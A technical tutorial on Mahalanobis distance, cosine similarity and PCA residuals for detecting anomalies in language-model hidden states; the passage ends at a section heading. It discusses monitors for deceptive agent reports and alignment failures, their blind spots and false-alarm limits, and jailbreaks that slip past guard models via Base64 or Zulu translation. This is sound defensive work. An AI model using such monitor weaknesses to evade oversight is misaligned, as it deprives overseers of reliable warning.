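# Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity and PCA residuals as anomaly detectors on language-model hidden states

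## Hidden states, the three scores and how a detector is judged

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that do not resemble a collection of normal ones. Detectors for language models often use the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes as it processes an input, instead of the text. A formula turns each vector into an anomaly score, a single number that is larger the less the vector resembles those of normal inputs. Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity and the principal component analysis (PCA) residual are among the simplest such formulas. All three are older than language models; the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published his distance in 1936.

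None of these scores needs examples of what it is meant to detect. A probe does, because it is a small classifier trained on vectors with labels such as "honest" and "deceptive". A developer who wants warning of misconduct that nobody has yet seen has no such labels, which is the main reason to consider scores this crude. How well they work depends on the shape of the cloud that the normal vectors form. The simplest assumption is that the cloud is Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Hidden states depart from this shape in several ways, not all of them harmless.

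### What a hidden state is

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. A transformer, the usual architecture, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps for the common modern design. At layer l, an attention block reads a normalised copy of the token's vector h_l, along with the copies for other tokens, and adds its output a_l to h_l. A second block, the MLP, reads a normalised copy of the result and adds its own output m_l. So

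h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l.

Each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. This running sum is the token's residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Many papers use "activation" to mean hidden state.

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 coordinates, so an input of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers. A detector typically scores just one vector of 4,096 coordinates, and the choice of vector can matter as much as the formula used to score it.

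An intermediate layer often works better than the final layer, which is the traditional choice. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 text-embedding tasks, such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The choice of layer also matters in anomaly detection. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer some questions by a faulty rule and used Mahalanobis distance to detect when they did so. They measured success by AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On addition questions, the score averaged 0.891 over the layers of Mistral 7B but reached 1.000 at layer 25; on Llama 3.1 8B it averaged 0.925 and reached 1.000 at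 layer 10. However, identifying the best layer this way requires labelled anomalies, which a developer looking for unknown anomalies does not have.

Detectors also differ in which tokens they use. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole input, so many detectors use that one; others average over all tokens. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, compared three options using a guard model they had trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. On its own, the guard model caught 38.8% of unsafe conversations of kinds absent from its training. Adding a Mahalanobis score on its last token raised this to 44.8%, while averaging over tokens gave 39.3% and taking the largest value of each coordinate gave 40.6%. When they computed the distance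 on the original model, before its training as a guard, all three options gave between 39.3% and 40.0%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the last token does better because it gathers information from the whole sequence and because guard training works through it in particular. The second explanation is probably the more important one, since the original model's last token also gathers information from the whole sequence but had no advantage.

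The last choice is whether to record the vector before or after normalisation. Hidden states get longer with depth because every layer adds something to them, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the growth is exponential in several models. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that lengths also vary widely within a layer. Normalisation reduces the standard deviation of these lengths by a factor of 10 to 100. It sets the length of every vector to the square root of the number of coordinates (64 for 4,096 coordinates), and then a learned factor for each coordinate changes the length slightly.

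A vector recorded after this step has therefore lost nearly all the information in its length. This hurts detection if anomalies tend to be unusually long or short, and helps if length is only noise. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the division itself doesn't affect it in models such as Llama, which divide without first subtracting the mean. However, the learned factors stretch some coordinates more than others, which changes the vector's direction and therefore its cosine similarity. Angles are also sensitive to a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest.

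### The fitting set and the three formulas

Every detector of this kind starts from a fitting set of normal inputs, which supplies its mean, covariance or principal components. Feng and colleagues used safe conversations, and Johnston and colleagues used easy questions that their models had learned to answer properly. An input is anomalous only in the sense that it is unlike those in the fitting set. Johnston and colleagues stress that the method therefore has the advantage of assuming nothing about how the odd behaviour arises.

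The drawback is that a high score shows only that a conversation differs from the fitting set, not that it is harmful. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from their fitting set. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard model combined with the Mahalanobis score flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the fitting set, the combination flagged 7.6% of the same conversations. The combination can also miss harmful conversations. It caught only 1.8% of those in which a model wrote insecure code.

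For the formulas, let x be the hidden state to score and μ the mean of the fitting set. The principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the fitting set varies along them. Write z_i for the distance of x from μ along component i, λ_i for the variance of the fitting set along that component, and p for the number of coordinates. Mahalanobis distance is then

D(x) = √( z_1²/λ_1 + z_2²/λ_2 + … + z_p²/λ_p ),

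the distance from the mean with each direction measured in its own standard deviations. The more usual notation is D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the fitting set, and the two are equal. D ranks points exactly as a Gaussian with that mean and covariance does, from most to least probable.

Cosine similarity to the mean is

cos(x, μ) = (x · μ) / (‖x‖ ‖μ‖),

the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with their lengths divided out. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Since an anomaly score should rise with strangeness, detectors use 1 − cos(x, μ) or simply flag low values.

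The PCA residual keeps the first k components and measures what they leave over:

r(x) = √( z_(k+1)² + … + z_p² ),

the length of the part of x − μ that the first k components do not reproduce.

D and r add up the same squared distances but weight them differently. Mahalanobis distance gives each direction the weight 1/λ_i, so a small step in a direction where normal inputs hardly vary contributes a lot to the distance. The residual gives weight 0 to the k directions of greatest variance and weight 1 to all the others. Both scores are measured from the mean, whereas cosine similarity measures an angle at the origin.

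### A two-dimensional example

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The normal ones have mean (10, 0) and standard deviations of 2 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. They spread mostly along the first axis, so that axis is the first principal component. The residual uses k = 1. Here are the scores of three new points, with straight-line distance from the mean for comparison.

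| Point | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Cosine to the mean | Residual after one component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 0) | 4 | 4/2 = 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (10, 1) | 1 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 0.995 | 1 |
| (18, 0) | 8 | 8/2 = 4 | 1 | 0 |

Straight-line distance ranks (10, 1) as the least anomalous of the three points, but Mahalanobis distance ranks it as the most anomalous. This is because normal points almost never lie that far from the axis, whereas a displacement of 4 along the axis is only two standard deviations.

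Cosine similarity misses (18, 0) because the point lies in the same direction as the mean. It gets the highest possible value, and so would (1000, 0). The point (10, 1) has a cosine of 0.995, so a threshold like 0.95 would let it pass, but a threshold based on the cosines of normal points would catch it. A normal point one standard deviation off the axis, (10, 0.2), has a cosine of 0.9998, which makes (10, 1) about 25 times further out when measured by 1 − cos.

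The residual of (18, 0) is also zero, but for a different reason. The point is displaced only along the component that PCA kept, and the residual excludes any displacement along that component, however large. The residual of (10, 1) is 1, which is meaningful only in comparison with the residuals of normal points, around 0.2 here.

Mahalanobis distance does best on these three points, but it also has weaknesses. It gives (18, 0) and (10, 0.8) the same score of 4, so it does not distinguish a shift along the cigar from one across it. The score of 5 for (10, 1) depends on the estimated vertical standard deviation of 0.2, and halving that estimate would double the score. Mahalanobis distance also uses only the mean and covariance of the fitting set. If the normal points form two tight groups around (8, 0) and (12, 0), the mean is still (10, 0) and the horizontal standard deviation is still about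 2. A new point at (10, 0), in the empty gap between the groups, then gets a Mahalanobis distance of 0. Its cosine is 1 and its residual is 0, so the other two scores miss it too.

### Thresholds, AUROC and recall

A detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually choose a false positive rate, the share of normal inputs that are flagged, and use a sample of normal inputs to find the threshold that gives that rate. Feng and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of 2,160 safe conversations, or about 22, scored above it. Recall is the share of anomalies that score above the same threshold.

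*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the minimum number of normal inputs needed to set a threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among m independent normal inputs, the true false positive rate can exceed α only if all m scored below the top α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Holding this probability to 5% requires 59 normal inputs for a false positive rate of 5% and, by the same formula, 299 for a rate of 1%. The guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution. In Gao's test on an agent whose tools returned malicious instructions, thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%. Repeated scoring also raises the chance of a false alarm. A detector with a 5% false positive rate that gets ten independent chances to fire during one harmless task will fire at least once in 40% of such tasks.

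The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) evaluates a detector without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting half. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing scores on different scales, and most papers report it.

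AUROC can also be very misleading. If 2% of normal inputs score higher than every anomaly and the other 98% score lower, the AUROC is 0.98. But a threshold that allows 1% false positives must fall within that top 2%, above every anomaly, so recall is zero. At a false positive rate just over 2%, recall is 100%. The part of the curve below a 1% false positive rate can contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so recall there has little effect on AUROC.

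Real detectors can have a high AUROC and still miss many positives at a low false positive rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on hidden states to detect false claims in AI agents' reports. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. There were only 37 deceptive runs, so 18.9% is seven runs, and the study counted false positives per turn but recall per run. The detector is also a probe rather than an anomaly score, though AUROC is calculated the same way for both. Gao reports a milder case, a monitor for high-stakes inputs with an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64% of those inputs at a threshold meant to allow a false positive rate of at most 5%. The actual rate was 0.7%, so the threshold was stricter than intended, which explains some of the missing recall.

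For a deployed monitor, the part of the ROC curve with low false positive rates usually matters most. Suppose a service handles a million normal conversations and 100 anomalous ones a day. At a 1% false positive rate and 50% recall, reviewers have to find 50 real cases among 10,000 false alarms each day. At a 5% false positive rate, there are 50,000 false alarms. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that recall at a 1% false positive rate can matter more than AUROC where monitoring is costly. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) points out that computer security researchers already compare attacks this way.

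AUROC and recall at a low false positive rate can move in opposite directions. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, optimising only the region below a 10% false positive rate. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the threshold for that rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms than before. A developer choosing by AUROC would therefore have kept the original monitor, despite its lower recall. Gao had already seen the test results before this experiment and calls it exploratory, and a version aimed at a 5% rate made recall worse.

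## Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned intent classifiers

A customer service dialogue system sorts each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance or sending a text message, and then acts on it. The classifier always picks an intent from the list, so the system will mishandle a request that fits none of them unless it can tell that the request is out of domain. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, used Mahalanobis distance to detect such requests. They took general-purpose transformers and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on labelled requests to classify intents. Then they measured how far each new request's vector was from those of the known intents. This method beat every other method they tried on all three of their datasets. Their models are small by current standards,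 but the same form of the score is still in use.

### One Gaussian for each class

Lee and colleagues (2018) designed the score for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Such a classifier usually ends in a softmax, which multiplies the final hidden state x by a weight vector w_c for each class c, adds a constant b_c, and gives the class a probability proportional to exp(w_c · x + b_c). Because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes, a softmax can give one class a very high probability even when the input is unlike anything in the training data. Lee and colleagues wanted a score that would show when an input is far from every class.

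They assumed that the vectors of class c follow a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c and a covariance Σ that all classes share. The density of that Gaussian is

f_c(x) = (2π)^(−p/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp( −D_c(x)²/2 ),

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ and D_c(x)² = (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean of class c. Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log f_c(x) = D_c(x)²/2 + (p/2) log 2π + ½ log |Σ|.

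The last two terms are the same for every input and every class, so the negative log-likelihood is half of D² plus a constant. An input x is therefore most likely under the class whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance. The anomaly score is the squared distance to that mean, min_c D_c(x)².

Fitting a Mahalanobis detector takes one pass over the training data. The developer averages the vectors of each class to get its mean μ_c, subtracts μ_c from each vector in the class, and estimates a single covariance matrix from all the differences. A new input's score is its smallest Mahalanobis distance to any class mean.

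Lee and colleagues chose Gaussians because of a link with the softmax. If class c has prior probability β_c, Bayes' rule makes its probability given x proportional to β_c exp(−D_c(x)²/2). Multiplying out the squared distance gives

D_c(x)² = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2 μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the same for all classes, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The remaining terms are linear in x, so Gaussian classes with a shared covariance always give a softmax classifier, with weights w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and biases b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c.

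A softmax classifier need not have Gaussian hidden states, since other distributions also lead to a softmax. Lee and colleagues claim only that the hidden states of a trained classifier might be Gaussian. As evidence, they report that assigning test images to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. But this accuracy depends only on which class mean is nearest, not on how far away it is, so it is weak evidence about the shape of each class's distribution.

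The term that cancels is important for anomaly detection. If a vector at one of the class means is moved ten standard deviations along a principal component on which the class means do not differ, every D_c² rises by 100. A softmax with the weights above still gives the same probabilities, but the anomaly score rises from 0 to 100.

Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested how well different scores detected photographs of house numbers as anomalies. AUROC was 0.899 for the highest softmax probability, 0.939 for plain Mahalanobis distance and 0.967 for ODIN, a refined softmax score. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN when they either combined distances from several layers or nudged each image slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it, and it reached 0.991 with both additions. However, they tuned these additions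 on a sample that included 1,000 of the anomalous images. When they instead tuned on images altered to fool the classifier, recall on the house numbers at a 5% false positive rate fell from 96.4% to 75.8%.

### What the score assumes

Writing the squared distance as a sum over principal components makes its assumptions easier to see. The covariance matrix factors as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns u_i of U are the principal components and the diagonal matrix Λ holds their variances λ_i. Its inverse is UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ, so D_c(x)² is the sum of z_i²/λ_i over all p components, with z_i = u_i · (x − μ_c). Because the developer has subtracted the class means, these components describe how vectors vary within a class.

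Suppose that x comes from the Gaussian of class c. The projections z_i are uncorrelated and jointly Gaussian, so they are independent, and each z_i/√λ_i is a standard normal variable. D_c² is the sum of the squares of these p variables, so it follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, which has mean p and variance 2p.

Podolskiy and colleagues got their best results with RoBERTa, a transformer whose base version has hidden states with 768 coordinates. For p = 768, D² has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of 39, and it exceeds 862 for 1% of normal inputs. A typical normal input is roughly one standard deviation from its class mean in each of 768 directions, so its D is about 28. In principle, a developer could set the threshold for D² at 862 without scoring any normal inputs. The score is the minimum over classes, so it can't exceed the distance to the input's own class,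 and the false positive rate would be at most 1%.

This result depends on the Gaussian assumption. For any distribution with covariance Σ, D² still has mean p, but its values can spread much more widely than a chi-square distribution's. With heavy tails, far more than 1% of normal inputs can exceed 862. The ranking depends less on that assumption than the threshold does, because within a class, D orders inputs from most to least probable for any elliptical distribution whose density falls with distance from the centre.

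Equal covariance is a separate assumption, and it can fail even when the classes are Gaussian. Suppose two equally common intents vary along one dimension, a tight one with a standard deviation of 1 and a loose one with a standard deviation of 3. The pooled variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the shared standard deviation is 2.24. An input at distance 3 from the tight intent's mean is three of that intent's standard deviations away but scores only D = 1.3. An input at distance 6 from the loose intent's mean is two of that intent's standard deviations away but scores D = 2.7. The detector will miss anomalies near tight intents and raise false alarms about loose ones.

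Developers accept a single covariance matrix for all classes because estimating one for each class usually takes more data than they have. CLINC150, one of the datasets in Podolskiy and colleagues' study, has about 15,000 training requests for 150 intents, or 100 per intent. A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct entries, and one estimated from 100 vectors has no inverse. Pooling the intents gives 15,000 vectors for estimating a single matrix.

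The chi-square result also assumes that the means and covariance are known. A developer has to estimate them, and with too few samples, new normal inputs get larger distances than the chi-square distribution predicts.

None of the studies in this section relies on the chi-square threshold. Podolskiy and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, evaluated their scores on test data by AUROC and by error rates at a fixed recall. These metrics measure how well D² ranks inputs, and D² can rank inputs well without following a chi-square distribution.

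### Results on three dialogue datasets

Podolskiy and colleagues used three datasets of short requests. CLINC150 has 4,500 test requests that belong to its 150 intents and 1,000 that belong to none. ROSTD has 12 intents and about 3,000 out-of-domain requests, many of them subjective, vague or emotional. SNIPS has seven intents and no out-of-domain requests, so Podolskiy and colleagues repeatedly left randomly chosen intents out of training and treated requests with those intents as out-of-domain.

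Mahalanobis distance was mainly compared with the highest softmax probability, with a lower probability treated as more anomalous. It was also compared with the best earlier method on dialogue data, a likelihood ratio between two language models, one trained on normal requests and the other on the same requests with random noise added. The softmax score and Mahalanobis distance were tested on transformers and on a convolutional network (CNN), an older type of model. The table gives AUROC, followed by the share of normal requests that the detector rejected when its threshold caught 95% of out-of-domain ones, both averaged over ten runs.

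| Model and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.914 / 37.0% | 0.977 / 12.3% | 0.835 / 65.1% |
| CNN, softmax | 0.941 / 26.4% | 0.952 / 22.2% | 0.937 / 24.4% |
| CNN, Mahalanobis | 0.952 / 16.4% | 0.981 / 7.6% | 0.871 / 49.3% |
| RoBERTa, softmax | 0.971 / 11.6% | 0.993 / 2.2% | 0.953 / 25.5% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 0.984 / 6.8% | 0.998 / 0.5% | 0.976 / 12.3% |

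RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance was best throughout. On CLINC150, it raised AUROC from 0.971 with softmax to 0.984. At 95% recall, it would wrongly reject about 306 of the 4,500 normal requests, compared with 522 for softmax. The SNIPS results are much less certain because they depend heavily on which intents are left out, and the 12.3% has a standard deviation of 10.3 points.

On CLINC150, changing the model helped more than changing the score. Replacing the CNN with RoBERTa and keeping the softmax score cut false rejections from 26.4% to 11.6%, and switching to Mahalanobis distance then cut them to 6.8%. On SNIPS, the CNN did considerably worse with Mahalanobis distance than with the softmax score, so Mahalanobis distance isn't the better score for every set of vectors. It held up better than the softmax score in distilled transformers, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger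 ones.

Many of the errors were requests close to a known intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages but none for reading them, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as normal. In SNIPS, results fell sharply when one of two similar search intents was known and the other was not. Some errors came from incorrect labels, such as a request for today's weather forecast that was labeled "out of domain" even though the dataset has a weather intent.

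### Why the score works without equal covariances

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, considered the shared covariance implausible and asked why Lee and colleagues' score works anyway. A softmax compares the inner products of x with the class weights, so direction matters most. The vectors of each class tend to spread out along their own ray from the origin, and one covariance cannot fit clusters that are elongated in different directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi show this for a network with two final coordinates, trained on handwritten digits, where the ellipses of equal Mahalanobis distance clearly do not match the clusters.

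Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that the useful information was in the directions that matter least for classification. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 final coordinates, and split the sum for D² into its first 9 terms and the other 503. The first 9 components held about 70% of the variance. On the house-number test, the first 9 terms alone had an AUROC of 0.881, below the 0.893 of ordinary straight-line distance. The other 503 alone had an AUROC of 0.941, slightly above the 0.939 of the full sum.

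They then checked how much these components contribute to classification, this time without first subtracting the class means. A classifier using the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as one using all 512. Using only components 10 to 512 reduced accuracy to 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing, but a Mahalanobis distance using those components still had an AUROC of 0.939. Directions that barely help distinguish the ten classes were therefore enough to detect the anomalies. If the shared covariance fits badly mainly in the directions that separate the classes, as Kamoi and Kobayashi expect, the poor fit does little harm because those directions contribute little to the score.

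A rough calculation shows how weak signals in many directions add up. Suppose the directions are independent and anomalies spread 1.2 times as widely as normal inputs in each. Over 9 directions, the average D² rises from 9 to 13, less than one standard deviation of the normal values, which is 4.2. Over 503 directions, it rises from 503 to 724, or seven standard deviations. Each direction alone provides little evidence of an anomaly. High-variance directions get no more weight than others because D² divides each squared projection by the variance in that direction.

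Kamoi and Kobayashi also removed the classes. Their marginal distance fits a single Gaussian, with one mean, to all the data. It matched the class-wise score on this test at 0.939 and was usually competitive with it on their other tests. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a later refinement, subtracts such a single-Gaussian distance from the class-wise one. If Mahalanobis distance mostly measures what the softmax ignores, combining it with a softmax score should help, and in most of their experiments it did. When detectors tuned on images of house numbers were tested on a different set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.829 for ODIN, 0.894 for the marginal distance and 0.964 for the two combined.

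This evidence all comes from images, but Podolskiy and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. In RoBERTa fine-tuned on CLINC150, the means of the 150 intents were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Their lengths varied by little more than 1%. Requests had an average cosine of 0.96 with the mean of their own intent. The CNN's class means pointed in much more similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.35 between them.

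Normal requests therefore sit close to 150 points, which span at most 150 directions of a much larger space. An unfamiliar request is less likely to stay near those directions. Podolskiy and colleagues split the marginal distance into terms ordered by variance and found that out-of-domain requests stood out in the terms after the 150th. These terms resemble a PCA residual, except that each squared projection is still divided by its variance. Neither the CNN nor RoBERTa before fine-tuning showed this pattern.

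They also compared the class-wise distance with the marginal one, with and without the leading terms. The differences were small, and all versions performed far better than Euclidean distance. The marginal version's performance declined least when they reduced the training data. A developer with a fine-tuned classifier may therefore not need labels to compute the distance, although the fine-tuning, which arranged the vectors in a way that suits this distance, did require them.

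### Models without fine-tuning

In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied Mahalanobis distance to BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet without fine-tuning them for a task. For each layer, they fitted one Gaussian to the roughly 15,000 token vectors from 1,000 sentences of ordinary English. Each token's score was its negative log-likelihood, which is half of D² plus a constant, and a sentence's score was the sum of its tokens' scores.

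Li and colleagues tested for linguistic anomalies using pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". They counted a pair as correct if the faulty sentence got the higher anomaly score. On a benchmark of 67,000 pairs, RoBERTa was right on 83.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. RoBERTa did best at layer 11 of 12, BERT at layer 9 and XLNet at layer 6, and all three got much worse at the last layer.

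This test is easier than the one Podolskiy and colleagues set. Each faulty sentence is compared only with its counterpart, which has the same topic and almost the same words. A deployed detector has no such counterpart and must use one threshold for all inputs. The difference matters because, in the lower layers, the score largely tracked word rarity, and rare words lie at the edge of the distribution even in normal sentences. The effect weakened towards the upper layers.

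Results also depended on the kind of fault. RoBERTa's distance was right in 97.1% of pairs testing subject-verb agreement and 76.7% of pairs like "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture". In pairs testing common sense, where prosecutors accuse either defendants or sheriffs of a crime, it was right in 48.5%, no better than chance. Yet when RoBERTa had to predict the critical word with that word hidden, it gave the more plausible word a higher probability in 93.9% of these pairs.

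In RoBERTa, grammatical errors raised the score from layers 3 and 4, whereas mismatches of meaning mostly raised it only from layer 9. In BERT and XLNet, only grammatical errors had a clear effect at any layer.

Li and colleagues knew of earlier evidence that such vectors are not always Gaussian, but kept the Gaussian as a default because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and in that sense adds the fewest assumptions. Their variations on the method suggest that describing the correlations between coordinates well mattered more than using a more flexible shape. Mixtures of 2 to 16 Gaussians, which can fit several clusters, had accuracies between 82.7% and 84.9%, compared with 83.0% for a single Gaussian. Ignoring the correlations lowered accuracy to 75.5%.

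The two studies do not conflict, although Podolskiy and colleagues found no clear split between known and unknown requests in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. An ungrammatical sentence is unusual for a model trained on general English, but a request that a dialogue system can't handle is ordinary English and is anomalous only relative to that system's list of intents. Fine-tuning encodes that list in the vectors. Consistent with this, Feng and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis score on the last token helped more when they computed it on their trained guard model than on the original model.

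### A current use: detecting new jailbreaks

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) applied the class-wise score to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. Guard models trained on plainly worded requests can miss them. In a preliminary test, LlamaGuard-8B caught 72 of 100 unsafe prompts, but only 12 after the researchers rewrote the same prompts in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

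AdaptiveGuard is a version of GPT-2 (137 million parameters) fine-tuned on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts. Its detector uses one mean for each of these two classes and a shared covariance. It averages the token vectors of the second-to-last layer and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer mean. It flags a prompt as new if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances in the training set. Unsafe prompts of a familiar kind therefore count as normal, and the classifier has to block them.

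Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,050 jailbreaks, produced by ten methods, and 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. It caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 96.1%, higher than for the three other scores they tried.

These figures imply about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although the threshold should have allowed only 1%. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues set the threshold on the same prompts used to fit the network and the covariance. Training prompts tend to have smaller distances than new prompts as a result of this fitting. A separate sample of ordinary prompts would have given a more realistic threshold.

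The detection rate is also hard to generalise for two reasons. First, the model's training included 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection, with an extra objective that separated its confidence on them from its confidence on ordinary prompts, so jailbreaks were not entirely new to it. Second, the test doesn't show whether the detector responds to the attack or just to its unusual form. One of the ten methods translates the unsafe prompt into Zulu and another encodes it in Base64, while the ordinary prompts were natural-language requests like those in training. A detector that flagged all Zulu text would score perfectly on the Zulu attack, and Feng and colleagues' false alarms on harmless Swahili conversations suggest this could happen.

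Each prompt that AdaptiveGuard flags triggers a small update to the model. In the tests, it reached its best defence against a new type of attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts was then 85%, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard-8B. But Yang and colleagues ran these updates only on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. In deployment, false alarms would also trigger updates, and unless someone reviewed them first, a few harmless questions in Zulu could teach the guard to block the language.

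## Estimating a covariance in thousands of dimensions

Podolskiy and colleagues estimated a covariance matrix for 768 coordinates from about 15,000 requests. Developers who monitor larger models often have far fewer samples and far more coordinates. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor for Llama-3-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, built from only 200 normal prompts. A covariance matrix of that size has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), never estimates this matrix, which would be difficult to do even if hidden states were perfectly Gaussian.

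### Fewer samples than coordinates

Once the mean is subtracted, n vectors span at most n − 1 directions. With 200 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,897 directions. Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so it is undefined. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, ignores the zero-variance directions, so the detector misses any anomaly that differs from normal inputs only in those directions. The pseudoinverse also gives all 200 fitting vectors the same D², 199²/200 or about 198, so they can't be used to choose a threshold.

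In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) measured how much estimating the covariance from few samples worsens detection in a language model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five requests for each of ROSTD's 12 intents. With a covariance estimated from those 60 requests, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.850. With a covariance estimated from the full training set of about 30,000 requests, the same network reached 0.989. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 requests, which are too few for the covariance matrix of 768 coordinates to have an inverse. Ranking inputs well therefore does not always require more samples than coordinates, perhaps because fine-tuning leaves much of the useful variation in a few hundred directions.

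### Why new normal inputs lie further out

When n exceeds p + 1, the sample covariance S of Gaussian data has an inverse, but new normal inputs still get larger distances than the fitting set. The average D² over the fitting set is p(n − 1)/n for any data, because the squared distances add up to the trace of S⁻¹ · (n − 1)S, which is (n − 1)p. For a new vector from the same Gaussian, the average is

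p(n − 1)(n + 1) / ( n(n − p − 2) ) ≈ p / (1 − p/n).

With p = 4,096 and n = 8,192, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is about 4,096 for the fitting set and about twice that, 8,196, for new normal inputs. A threshold set so that 1% of the fitting set exceeds it would be about 4,245. The squared distances of new normal inputs have a standard deviation of 256, so their mean is 15 standard deviations above this threshold and the detector flags nearly all of them.

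The cause is sampling error in the variances. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. With two samples per coordinate, the estimated variances along the principal components range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The component with variance 0.09 was chosen because the fitting set varies little along it. New inputs have variance 1 along that component, so dividing by 0.09 multiplies their squared displacement by about 11. Overestimated variances along other components don't offset this, since the reciprocal of the estimated variance averages 2 over all components instead of 1.

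More data helps slowly. With ten samples per coordinate, or 40,960 in all, the average squared distance for new inputs is still 11% too high. In high dimensions, the distances of normal inputs vary so little relative to their average that this error puts about 99% of new inputs above the threshold that 1% of the fitting set exceeds.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, found the same gap in simulations that drew fitting and test points from one Gaussian with 2,000 coordinates. If the covariance were known, a typical point would have a D of 44.7. When the covariance was estimated from 5,000 fitting points, an outlier needed a D above 62 to stand out from normal test points. With 20,000 fitting points, that threshold fell to 50. An estimator designed to resist outliers in the fitting set widened the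 gap.

### One large shift among 4,096 directions

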